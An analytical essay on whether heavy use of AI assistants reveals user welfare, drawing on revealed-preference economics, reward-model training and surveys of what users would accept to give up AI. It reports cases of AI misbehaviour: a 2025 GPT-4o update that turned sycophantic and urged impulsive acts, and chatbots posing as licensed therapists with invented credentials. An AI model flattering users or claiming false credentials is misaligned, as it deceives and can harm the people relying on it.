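# Revealed preference and user welfare as standards for AI assistants

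## The argument from heavy use

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes and carries out tasks in conversation with its user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known, and Meta AI, which Meta builds into its apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Companies train assistants towards an objective, so they need a standard for what makes an assistant good. Two competing standards are revealed preference and welfare. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses when other options are available, and by that standard an assistant is good if people keep choosing it. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A developer with a welfare-based target trains or tests the assistant by its effects on users' welfare, whether use rises or falls.

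The two standards agree for much ordinary use. Someone who asks for a recipe, cooks it and comes back the next week has both chosen the assistant and gained from it. The dispute is over heavy use, meaning frequent or long use, whether it is good or bad for the user.

Many people use AI assistants, and much of that use is personal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Patel in a 2025 podcast interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that almost a billion people were using Meta AI each month. Palazzolo and Holmes reported in *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT* that queries unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of all ChatGPT queries in the year to June 2025. Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, has 20 million monthly users, according to The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*. About 16% of adults use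 AI companions, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

### The argument in steps

The case for letting use decide runs like this:

1. Heavy use of assistants is voluntary and people have alternatives, so heavy use reveals a preference.
2. What people prefer, as their choices show it, is the best evidence of what is good for them.
3. Manipulation or addiction produces some use, but such use is the exception, and whoever alleges it must show it.
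4. A developer or auditor who sets a welfare-based target puts their own judgement in place of the user's.

So heavy use should count as success unless there is specific evidence against it.

Heavy use counts as evidence of welfare because the argument infers preference from use and welfare from preference. The premise about manipulation and addiction determines who bears the burden of proof when someone doubts that evidence. Premise 4 is of a different sort and contains two claims. The first is that users know more about their own lives than an auditor with a sample of their conversations. The second is the moral claim that a mistaken choice may still be the user's to make, which holds even if the auditor knows better.

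The moral claim clearly counts against blocking people from an assistant they want. It less clearly supports the conclusion about what a company should count as success and therefore train for. A company can respect people's choice to use an assistant heavily without making heavy use its goal. Defenders can reasonably reply that a developer must train towards something, and that any target other than what users choose will be somebody's idea of what users ought to want.

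Three hypothetical users illustrate the issue. A programmer keeps an assistant open for nine hours a day at work to write and check code. The programmer did the job without it until recently and still could, but more slowly. A lonely person with few friends nearby talks to an assistant every evening, often until bedtime. A student has an assistant write the essays for a course, changes a few sentences, hands them in and gets good marks.

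All three look like excellent customers in a company's usage figures. The premise that they use the assistant voluntarily and have alternatives fits some of them better than others. The programmer's employer may by now expect the faster pace. The lonely person's realistic alternative on a given day may be talking to no one, so the choice is real but is little evidence that the conversation is good. The student has the most freedom, since they could always write the essay themselves, but their benefit looks the most doubtful.

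### A strong version and a modest one

Premise 2 is ambiguous. On a strong reading, welfare consists in getting what one chooses, so the evening with the assistant is good for the lonely person because the lonely person chose it. This makes the step from preference to welfare true by definition. But it also implies that an addicted user who chooses another hour is better off for it, and it is then hard to see why addiction should be an exception. A defender can say that only choices free of addiction and manipulation count. That requires a standard other than choice to decide which choices count, so hours of use alone can't show that a user is better off.

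On the modest view, choice is good evidence of welfare, and critics bear the burden of proof. Suppose the student looks back in June and wishes they had written the essays themselves. On the strong view, this wish is one more preference, formed later, with no special authority over the choices made in autumn. On the modest view, it is evidence that those choices were a mistake, to be weighed against the choices themselves. The modest view can be right in general even if a particular user chose badly, so it is much harder to dismiss than the strong view. It is also closer to what people say in public.

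### Who argues this way

Patel asked Zuckerberg how to make sure that people's relationships with AI are healthy. Zuckerberg answered that ruling things out in advance tends to cut off value, and that people "know what's valuable in their lives." When an observer thinks something is bad but the person doing it finds it really valuable, he said, the person is right most of the time and the observer has not yet understood why. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from the same week, he regretted deferring to "so-called experts" around 2017, when Facebook cut back on video, and guessed that users are right nine times out of ten.

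This is the modest version of the argument, and it makes the burden of proof explicit. Taken literally, it sets the odds at nine to one in the user's favour. Evidence against a given kind of use would have to be nine times more likely if the use were bad than if it were good just to make the odds even. That standard is high but not absurd. The number is the weak point, because it is Zuckerberg's impression of past disputes about social media and isn't based on a count.

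Patel half agreed. He called himself fairly libertarian, but doubted that people on TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend there. In both interviews, Zuckerberg's principle concerns things that people *think* or *say* are valuable, so it doesn't cover heavy use by people who wish they used the product less. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want. Heavy use provides only the first of the three guides for Meta AI he had listed earlier in the conversation, which were revealed preferences, the value people report and what they say they want.

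Users may also not know what they are using. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* pointed out that chatbots on Meta's AI Studio had posed as licensed therapists with made-up credentials. A lonely person who values such a chatbot may be valuing something that does not exist. A defender of the modest version can readily accept this, because it is the kind of specific evidence that premise 3 requires.

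Zuckerberg went further in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies deliberately addict children. He was discussing Instagram, but the same reasoning applies to AI assistants. According to the Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), he said that Meta had dropped its goals for time spent in favour of utility, on the basic assumption that "if something is valuable, people will use it more." The Daily Journal reported that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

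The assumption is probably true, but the argument needs its converse, that if people use something more, it is valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, raised this problem by asking whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure what to say to that and did not think it applied. If both value and addiction raise use, heavy use is evidence of value only to the extent that addiction is rare, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had defended a stronger form of that premise the week before, testifying that he disagrees with the idea of clinical addiction to social media (Ortutay, 2026).

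For assistants, the fullest defence concerns lonely users. *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (Sotala, 2023), a blog essay also posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from users' own accounts. One man thought his chatbot's affection had kept his family together, because it made him want to treat his wife the same way. Another user, lonely in a new city, talked to ChatGPT late into the night and found it a great comfort, then deleted it because something felt off.

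Sotala, who discloses that he works for a company making coaching chatbots, compares emotional needs to hunger. A starving person thinks only of food, eats a lot, and once full turns to other things. So the first weeks of obsessive use may be closer to infatuation than to addiction. He also argues that if only humans can meet some needs, the person will notice that a chatbot leaves those needs unmet and will keep looking elsewhere.

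This is premise 2 with a mechanism added. Anecdotes can't establish it, but it can be tested. If the hunger comparison is right, a lonely person's use should rise, level off and leave more time for other people. If their evening sessions only got longer over a year, that would count against it.

### How companies set an assistant's objective

Companies already settle some of this dispute in practice when they train assistants. After a model has learned to produce text, developers show it examples of good answers and then improve it by scoring its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so whatever goes into the scores is in effect the objective.

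The scores often start from people comparing two answers. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the method for Meta's social chatbots, where trained annotators pick the more engaging of two replies. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a number *r* such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Economists use the same formula to estimate how much shoppers value goods from what they buy, so this is revealed preference in a fairly literal sense. Oddly, though, the annotator is choosing a reply for somebody else's conversation.

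Companies can close that gap by using users' own choices. As quoted by ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Users loved the result, but early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

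*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest published experiment. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it, at different weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

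| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which are uses that attract lonely users. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The goodbyes arose because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so training on hearts made the model more likely to end chats. In some cases it wished users a fantastic day turn after turn when they had typed gibberish. Users chose to give the hearts, but training on those choices produced behaviour that nobody had asked for.

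Before a release, companies usually run an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. Nie and colleagues ran theirs for seven days and measured breadth, the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With the other version, depth fell by 2.9% among live users, even though the reward model had rated its replies higher about 71% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high figure. The trial can therefore correct the reward model, but a week of engagement data can't show whether users were glad of that engagement a month later.

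Retention figures measure use over longer periods. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It said it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is the argument from heavy use. By that reasoning, the programmer, the lonely person and the student all count as successes.

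This bears on premise 4, the charge that a welfare-based target replaces the user's judgement with the developer's, because developers' judgement is already in the objective. Somebody at Meta decided that hearts should count, and how much. A defender may say that choosing how to measure users' choices is more modest than overruling them. That seems fair for the choice between hearts and thumbs-up, but it does not cover the safety reward. Han and colleagues kept that reward to limit the influence of hearts, having found that the two conflicted, partly because users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one.

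OpenAI faced the same decision in April 2025, when it tested an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well in A/B tests. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had also raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed users coming back. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, to the point of fuelling anger and urging impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and said that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

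Defenders of the argument can fairly say that the system worked as premise 3 requires, because specific evidence of harm appeared and overrode the presumption. But the evidence they rank highest, users' choices in a live trial, had favoured the release, and the warning came from a few testers with a hunch.

The earlier GPT-4o remained available, and some users became devoted to it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that many of them were in revolt, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. Their revealed preference was unusually clear, since they kept returning to the old model when the same company offered a newer one. Premise 4 is most appealing in a case like this, where the users had compared the two models themselves and the developer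 decided against their choice.

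## What revealed preference can show

The argument's first premise is that heavy use reveals a preference. Economists have a precise theory of when choices reveal preferences. It began in 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from what people buy. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, meaning satisfaction that nobody could observe. Many had since stopped trying to measure it, but Samuelson complained that much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept."

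Readers have often taken Samuelson for a behaviourist, someone who thinks economics should deal only with behaviour. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that this is a mistake and that Samuelson favoured ordinal utility from about mid-1938. An ordinal utility function ranks options from worse to better without measuring how much better. So revealed preference theory offers at most a ranking, and only if a person's choices pass a test.

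### A test of consistency

Economists call Samuelson's test the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B. To satisfy the axiom, they may buy B only when A is too expensive. In symbols, let x_t be the bundle bought on occasion t and p_t the prices at the time, so that p_t · x_t is the cost of the bundle (each quantity times its price, added up). The axiom is then:

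If p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s, and the two bundles differ, then p_s · x_t > p_s · x_s.

For example, someone learning statistics has 10 credits a month to spend on help from an AI assistant or a human tutor. The prices change between May and June.

| Month | Price of a session (assistant, tutor) | Sessions bought (assistant, tutor) | Cost | Cost of the other month's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |
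| June | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |

In May the learner turned down June's sessions, which would have left them with 2 unspent credits. In June they turned down May's sessions, which would also have left them with 2. No fixed ranking of the two sets of sessions can explain both choices.

The generalised axiom extends the test to longer chains of choices and allows for ties. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it with two relations. A bundle x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, written x_t R x_s, if x_s would have cost the same or less when the person bought x_t (p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s). It is strictly revealed preferred, written x_t P x_s, if x_s would have cost less. Choices satisfy the generalised axiom if they contain no cycle of the form

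x_1 R x_2 R … R x_K, and x_K P x_1.

Someone who takes A over B, B over C and then C over A, with money to spare at least once, fails.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all the evidence of consistency there is to find. By his theorem, the following statements about a finite set of purchases at positive prices are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- Some utility function U explains them, in the sense that U(x_t) ≥ U(y) for every bundle y the person could have afforded on occasion t. This function can always be continuous, concave (roughly, extra sessions add less and less) and strictly increasing (more is always better).
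- There are numbers u_t, and positive numbers λ_t, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions.

Here u_t is the utility of a purchase and λ_t is the worth of one more credit at the time. Dziewulski and colleagues include a fourth equivalent statement, that the purchases fit a preference under which, for any bundle, some slightly different bundle is better. The theory needs an assumption like this because a person indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradiction.

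The learner's purchases in May and June cannot both satisfy the inequalities. May's purchase requires u_June ≤ u_May − 2λ_May, because June's sessions would have cost 2 credits less. June's purchase requires u_May ≤ u_June − 2λ_June. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_May + λ_June), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Afriat later proposed a measure of how severe such a failure is. Here the contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 20% of the budget, so the learner is not wildly inconsistent.

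Now suppose that at the same prices the learner had bought 6 assistant sessions and 2 tutor sessions in May, and 2 and 6 in June. Each month's bundle again costs 10, but the other month's would have cost 14, so the choices don't contradict each other. If a is the number of assistant sessions and h the number with the human tutor, the function U = min(a + 2h, 2a + h) explains both purchases. It gives both bundles a score of 10, and nothing the learner could have afforded in either month scores higher. But some other functions rank June's bundle above May's and fit equally well, because the learner never had to choose between the two. Consistent choices can therefore leave open which of two things a person prefers.

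### Addiction can pass the test

A person with a behavioural addiction, meaning a loss of control over an activity that continues despite serious harm to their life, might face the same prices and spend every credit on the assistant, buying 10 sessions in May and 5 in June. June's bundle would have cost 5 credits in May, so May's bundle is strictly revealed preferred to it. May's bundle would have cost 20 credits in June, when the person had only 10. These choices are consistent, and would be even if the person had lost a job over the sessions and badly wanted to stop.

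The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defend the revealed-preference approach, accept this possibility. Econlib (2006) quotes a passage in which they suppose that drug addicts might satisfy the strong axiom, a version of the test that doesn't allow ties. This is a thought experiment, and they cite no data on addicts, but the arithmetic above shows that the axioms don't rule it out.

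The learner who failed the test may be doing fine. Perhaps they needed a tutor for an exam in May and by June wanted only quick answers to small questions. The test assumes that tastes stay the same, so an ordinary change of circumstances can look like a contradiction. Whether a learner passes is therefore weak evidence of whether they benefited or were harmed. Afriat's theorem implies that any purchases that pass the test fit a utility function in which every extra session makes the buyer better off, so purchases alone can never show that a session harmed the buyer.

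### When another hour is free

The test depends on changes in prices and budgets, which most people who use an assistant don't face. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, notes that companies largely offered assistants to consumers for free. A monthly subscription has a price, so the decision to subscribe can reveal something about a user's preferences, but once the user has paid, another hour of use costs nothing more.

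Suppose a user's other purchases stay the same while their time with a free assistant goes from 20 minutes a day to 300 and back to 20. All three patterns cost the same, so none is revealed to be strictly preferred to another. Violating the generalised axiom requires a strict preference, so no pattern of minutes can violate it. The weak axiom is no more useful, because under it any change in minutes would be a contradiction. Afriat's theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes positive prices, and if more time with the assistant were always better and free, a rational user would never stop using it.

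Users do log off, because their time is limited. A defender of the argument can reply that time is the main thing users give up, and that people who spend hours on a product are giving up a good deal for it. This reply is partly right. Someone who uses the assistant for an hour gives up any fee for that hour plus the value of the best other use of the hour. Their use therefore does show that, at that moment, they preferred the assistant to whatever else they were considering.

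Usage figures don't measure the value of what users would otherwise have done with their time. A parent who loses an hour of sleep to talk to an assistant gives up a lot, while a lonely person with an empty evening may give up almost nothing, yet their logs look the same.

The test also requires the trade-off between different uses of time to change, which it rarely does. Suppose the lonely person has three free hours on some evenings and five on others, and divides them between the assistant and everything else. Each hour with the assistant always leaves one hour less for everything else. The choice on any five-hour evening is then strictly revealed preferred to the choice on any three-hour evening, and choices on evenings of equal length tie, so again no pattern of choices can fail the test. The trade-off would change if the person's closest friend, who lived an hour away, moved next door.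 An hour together used to take three hours with the journey, and now it takes one. If the lonely person still spends every evening with the assistant, that is much stronger evidence of what they prefer than another year of the old routine would be.

If the programmer's employer expects the pace that the assistant makes possible, the programmer would risk their job by not using it. Using it nine hours a day then reveals a preference for staying employed. Whether they use it for their own projects at the weekend is better evidence of whether they prefer working with it, since no manager sets the pace there.

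Defaults weaken the inference further. Someone who types a question into an app's search box and gets an answer from an assistant chose to search, but may not have thought about the assistant. A company could learn more by switching the assistant off and counting how many people switch it back on. The users devoted to GPT-4o did something similar. Caoui points out that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after releasing GPT-5, because many users still preferred the older model's style despite the newer one's superior intelligence. But their choice can't show whether spending three hours a day with either model is a good idea.

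### Sen's objections

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in a series of articles beginning in 1973 that one can't infer a person's preference from a choice without knowing something about their reasons.

Which of two options a person chooses can depend on what else is on the menu. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take the same apple if there were a second one. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between taking that apple and taking nothing, yet the guest is behaving sensibly. The menu can also change what people believe. You might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decline if the invitation is to tea or cocaine, because you learn something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

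People's choices depend on what they believe about their options, even when the options stay the same. Someone who confided in one of the chatbots that posed as licensed therapists revealed a preference for therapy, but perhaps not for chatbots.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen added commitment, which means choosing one option while expecting another available option to be better for oneself. The programmer might work at the assistant's pace so that colleagues don't have to cover for them, and might be worse off as a result. Their use of the assistant would then be voluntary, informed and consistent, but premise 2 would still fail because the programmer wasn't choosing for their own benefit.

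Economists' standard reply to the apple example is that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and that the guest is consistent once we describe them properly. This seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to rely on usage figures. To describe the options properly, the analyst has to know what the guest cares about, which the choice was supposed to reveal. An evening with the assistant when no friend is free may be a different option from the same evening after turning a friend down, but both appear in the figures as three hours of use.

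### Economics without welfare

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) take a more radical position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, arguing that economics doesn't need evidence about what goes on in people's minds. On their view, a theory's content is what it predicts about choices, and two theories that predict the same choices don't really differ. In passages quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015), they write that economic data can "at best" reveal what someone wants or has chosen in a particular situation. Standard welfare economics takes those preferences as given and evaluates how well institutions serve them. Using psychology to tell people that they'd be happier choosing differently is, in their words, "a form of social activism."

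If they are right, Sen's objections do not apply, because an economist who calls something preferred is only summarising choices and makes no claim about how well anyone's life is going. Addicts who satisfy the axioms are not a problem for this position either. The position is coherent, and a defender of heavy use may be tempted to adopt it, especially since the charge of activism sounds so much like premise 4.

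Gul and Pesendorfer protect their theory by declining to infer what is good for people from what they choose. The argument from heavy use needs that inference, so it can't be defended in the same way. If "users prefer the assistant" only means that users chose it, that preference gives a company no reason to count the choice as a success. Econlib agrees with Gul and Pesendorfer that if two fields are about totally different things, the results of one can't contradict the results of the other. By the same reasoning, the results of one can't support the other, so if psychological evidence of harm can't contradict the theory, the theory can't provide evidence of benefit.

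Gul and Pesendorfer's approach has critics within economics too. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, replied that even the standard economics they defend has content that no general choice procedure could reveal. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. Share prices depend both on how much investors dislike risk and on what they expect to happen, and an economist can't tell from prices alone which of the two has changed. Surveys of investors' expectations might show which.

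Noahpinion also argues that welfare measures based on choice are no less a form of activism than the others, because somebody still has to decide how to combine different people's choices, for instance by adding them up or by looking only at whoever is worst off. A commenter fairly objected that Gul and Pesendorfer's essay was about the welfare of individuals, which is a separate matter. But that objection doesn't help a company that judges its assistant by total hours. The company has in effect decided that the programmer at nine hours a day counts 108 times as much as someone who spends five minutes a day looking up recipes, a weighting that doesn't follow from anyone's choices.

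Noahpinion concedes that no psychological measure had become a popular replacement for choice, and that the difficulty of using brain data in economics had confirmed the pair's warnings. Some economists have since tried to keep choice as the basis of welfare while excluding choices made under bad conditions, but this gives up the idea that use alone is enough to show benefit.

### Telling what people want from how they err

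In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a company that watched a person in every situation couldn't work out from behaviour alone what they really want and where they slip up.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weakness of will. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer wants to recover R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so more observation can't help.

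Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces π whatever the person wants. So every reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

The lonely person talks to the assistant past midnight every night, and at least three explanations predict exactly this behavior. They may value the company more than the sleep and be choosing well, or they may value the sleep more but can't bring themselves to stop. They could even hate every minute and have a decision process that reliably picks what they want least.

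Choosing the simplest account, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve this problem, though it normally solves problems of this kind in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and acts as they do anyway, or a person who wants exactly whatever they do and so is never wrong. A realistic account, with particular wants and biases, is probably longer than either. For any account, there is also another of about the same length in which all the wants are reversed and the planner reverses them back.

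The strong version of premise 2 describes the second of those absurd people. That account fits all the data because it would fit any data.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result to show that if an AI system makes no assumptions about a person's rationality, then whatever it does, it falls short by at least half the maximum possible amount according to some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. In practice, people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone.

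Several assumptions would break the tie. The simplest, which economists have traditionally made when using revealed preference, is that people choose perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an often acceptable approximation, but add that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A weaker assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. With two options, this gives the formula companies use to train reward models on people's comparisons of answers. It works if the slips are random, but if people repeatedly err in the same direction, the model will represent the error as a preference.

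A third approach is to assume a specific kind of error, such as giving too much weight to the next few minutes, and estimate its strength together with the person's wants. Models of self-control do this. One could also treat what people say about their choices on reflection as evidence of what they want. If the student wishes in June that they had written their own essays, that wish would then be evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such judgements are unstable too, and can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

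None of this shows that the lonely person is making a mistake. A critic who says they can't stop and a defender who says they don't want to are both relying on an assumption. But the argument does affect premise 4, the complaint about developers' judgement. If behaviour can't establish what users want without an assumption about how well they choose, then a developer who trains for use is also making a judgement about users. That judgement may be right for recipes and wrong for late-night conversations.

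Votes between answers are probably the best choice data on assistants, and they show what better data can achieve. Caoui studied votes on LMArena, a public website where a user types a question, gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for one. This avoids several of the problems above, because both answers are free and shown together, neither is a default or an employer's choice, and users can't vote for a brand. Caoui used the votes to estimate how much users value different features of an answer, letting those tastes vary with the question.

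Users favoured models that do well on standard tests of ability. But once Caoui accounted for test scores, users were somewhat less keen on models that reason at length before answering, which he attributes to the wait. Complex language helped answers to maths and coding questions but usually hurt answers that gave practical guidance. Caoui estimates that the models available in July 2025 were worth 38% more to the average user than those of a year earlier if people pick the best model for each question, and 54% more if they stay with one company. About 61% of the average user's gain came from more capable models. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance.

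Votes are much better evidence of preference than minutes of use, but they only rank answers against each other. They can't show whether the user would have been better off not asking at all. They also don't measure value in dollars, so Caoui had to use an existing survey estimate of what assistants are worth to people, based on how much they would need to be paid to give them up.

It also remains hard to tell what users want from what they get wrong. Caoui found that users strongly disliked tentative answers. They may have wanted clear advice and been right to mark down hedging, or they may have mistaken confidence for accuracy. In the second case, a model trained on their votes would learn to sound sure when it shouldn't. The votes would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to check how often the tentative answers were the correct ones.

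## What people would need to be paid to give up AI assistants

Offering users money to give up a free assistant can show how much they value it. Their hours of use can't show this, because another hour costs them nothing. Economists define a person's willingness to accept as the smallest payment for which they would give something up for a set time. A user who turns down $100 to go without AI for a month has in effect paid $100 to keep it, which is much closer to the kind of choice that revealed-preference theory needs. Studies that make such offers provide the best evidence for the argument from heavy use.

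### The valuations

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI tools whether they would give up all of them for one month, starting the next morning, for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. A single answer reveals little about that person's valuation, but because the offers were random, the share of people who refused each amount shows how valuations vary across users.

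The survey had 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

For the 2025 median, the text of the paper also gives $2.27, but the $3.39 in its table agrees with its abstract.

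Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The researchers estimated it by multiplying the mean of $124.50 a month by 115.3 million users and twelve months, which gives about $172 billion. They estimated that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on AI in 2025. On these figures, American users alone get about twelve times as much value from AI as consumers everywhere pay for it.

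The total has kept growing, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. But the growth since March came from new users, while the average user came to value AI slightly less.

Frequency of use predicted valuations better than anything else in the survey. After allowing for age, income, type of use and other factors, the median for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent users. Using AI at work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added only $2.90. This considerably strengthens the argument from heavy use. Most frequent users don't seem to be people who talk to an assistant for hours a day because it is free and always available, but would give it up for a few dollars.

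### More free time at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) adds evidence from what people do, using the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, the researchers measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could later take over. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and the researchers used that difference to estimate the effect of adopting it.

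Blank and colleagues found that ChatGPT adopters spent no more or less time on productive tasks such as education and job search, but far more on leisure sites. Leisure's share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points. People mostly opened ChatGPT in the middle of productive tasks, so the most likely explanation is that they finished these tasks faster and spent the saved time on leisure. The researchers fitted a model of how households divide their time and concluded that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

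If that is right, it supports the case for heavy use. I would give more weight to the direction of the effect than to its size.

A household with one standard deviation more of the relevant browsing was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method therefore multiplies small differences between households by about 40, including any that had another cause. The data also leave out phones. Counting extra leisure browsing as a gain assumes that the browsing people choose makes them better off, which is premise 2.

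### Where the value lies

The mean valuation in March 2026 was more than ten times the median, so a minority of users must account for most of the total. The fitted demand curve shows how small a minority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues model the chance that a user accepts an offer as a logistic function of the logarithm of the amount. Rearranged, the share of users who keep AI when offered p dollars is

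S(p) = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b).

Here m is the median, since at p = m the share is exactly one half. The exponent b determines how quickly users give in as the offer rises. The mean is the area under this curve up to the highest offer:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ S(p) dp.

With m = 11.48, the mean is about $127 if b is 0.40 and about $124.50, the reported figure, if b is 0.41. So b is about 0.41, which is low enough that multiplying the offer by ten multiplies (p/m)^b by only about 2.6, and many users still refuse.

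| Offer for one month | Share who keep AI, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The area under the curve is about $38 between $0 and $100 and about $86 between $100 and $500, so 69% of the surplus lies above $100. If we count by person, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 hold more than 90% of the surplus, while the other 71% value a month of AI at about $13 on average.

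How to interpret the $172 billion therefore depends mostly on the reasons fewer than a third of users have for refusing. The programmer from the earlier example might refuse $500 because a slow month would put their job at risk. The lonely person might refuse it because their evenings would be empty, and someone with a behavioural addiction might refuse it because they can't face stopping. All three refusals add the same amount to the total.

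The curve also fits poorly at the top, where it matters most. It implies that 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% of those surveyed did.

### Limits of the survey

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up. People often answer differently when the money is real, but the survey's figures aren't necessarily too high. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, tested the method partly by paying people to leave Facebook for a time, and judged the results consistent. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a median of $37.76 a month from the Facebook study with real payments, with higher valuations among people who spent longer on the site. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that real payments produced valuations of Facebook 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. If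 the same ratio held for AI, the median valuation would be about $40.

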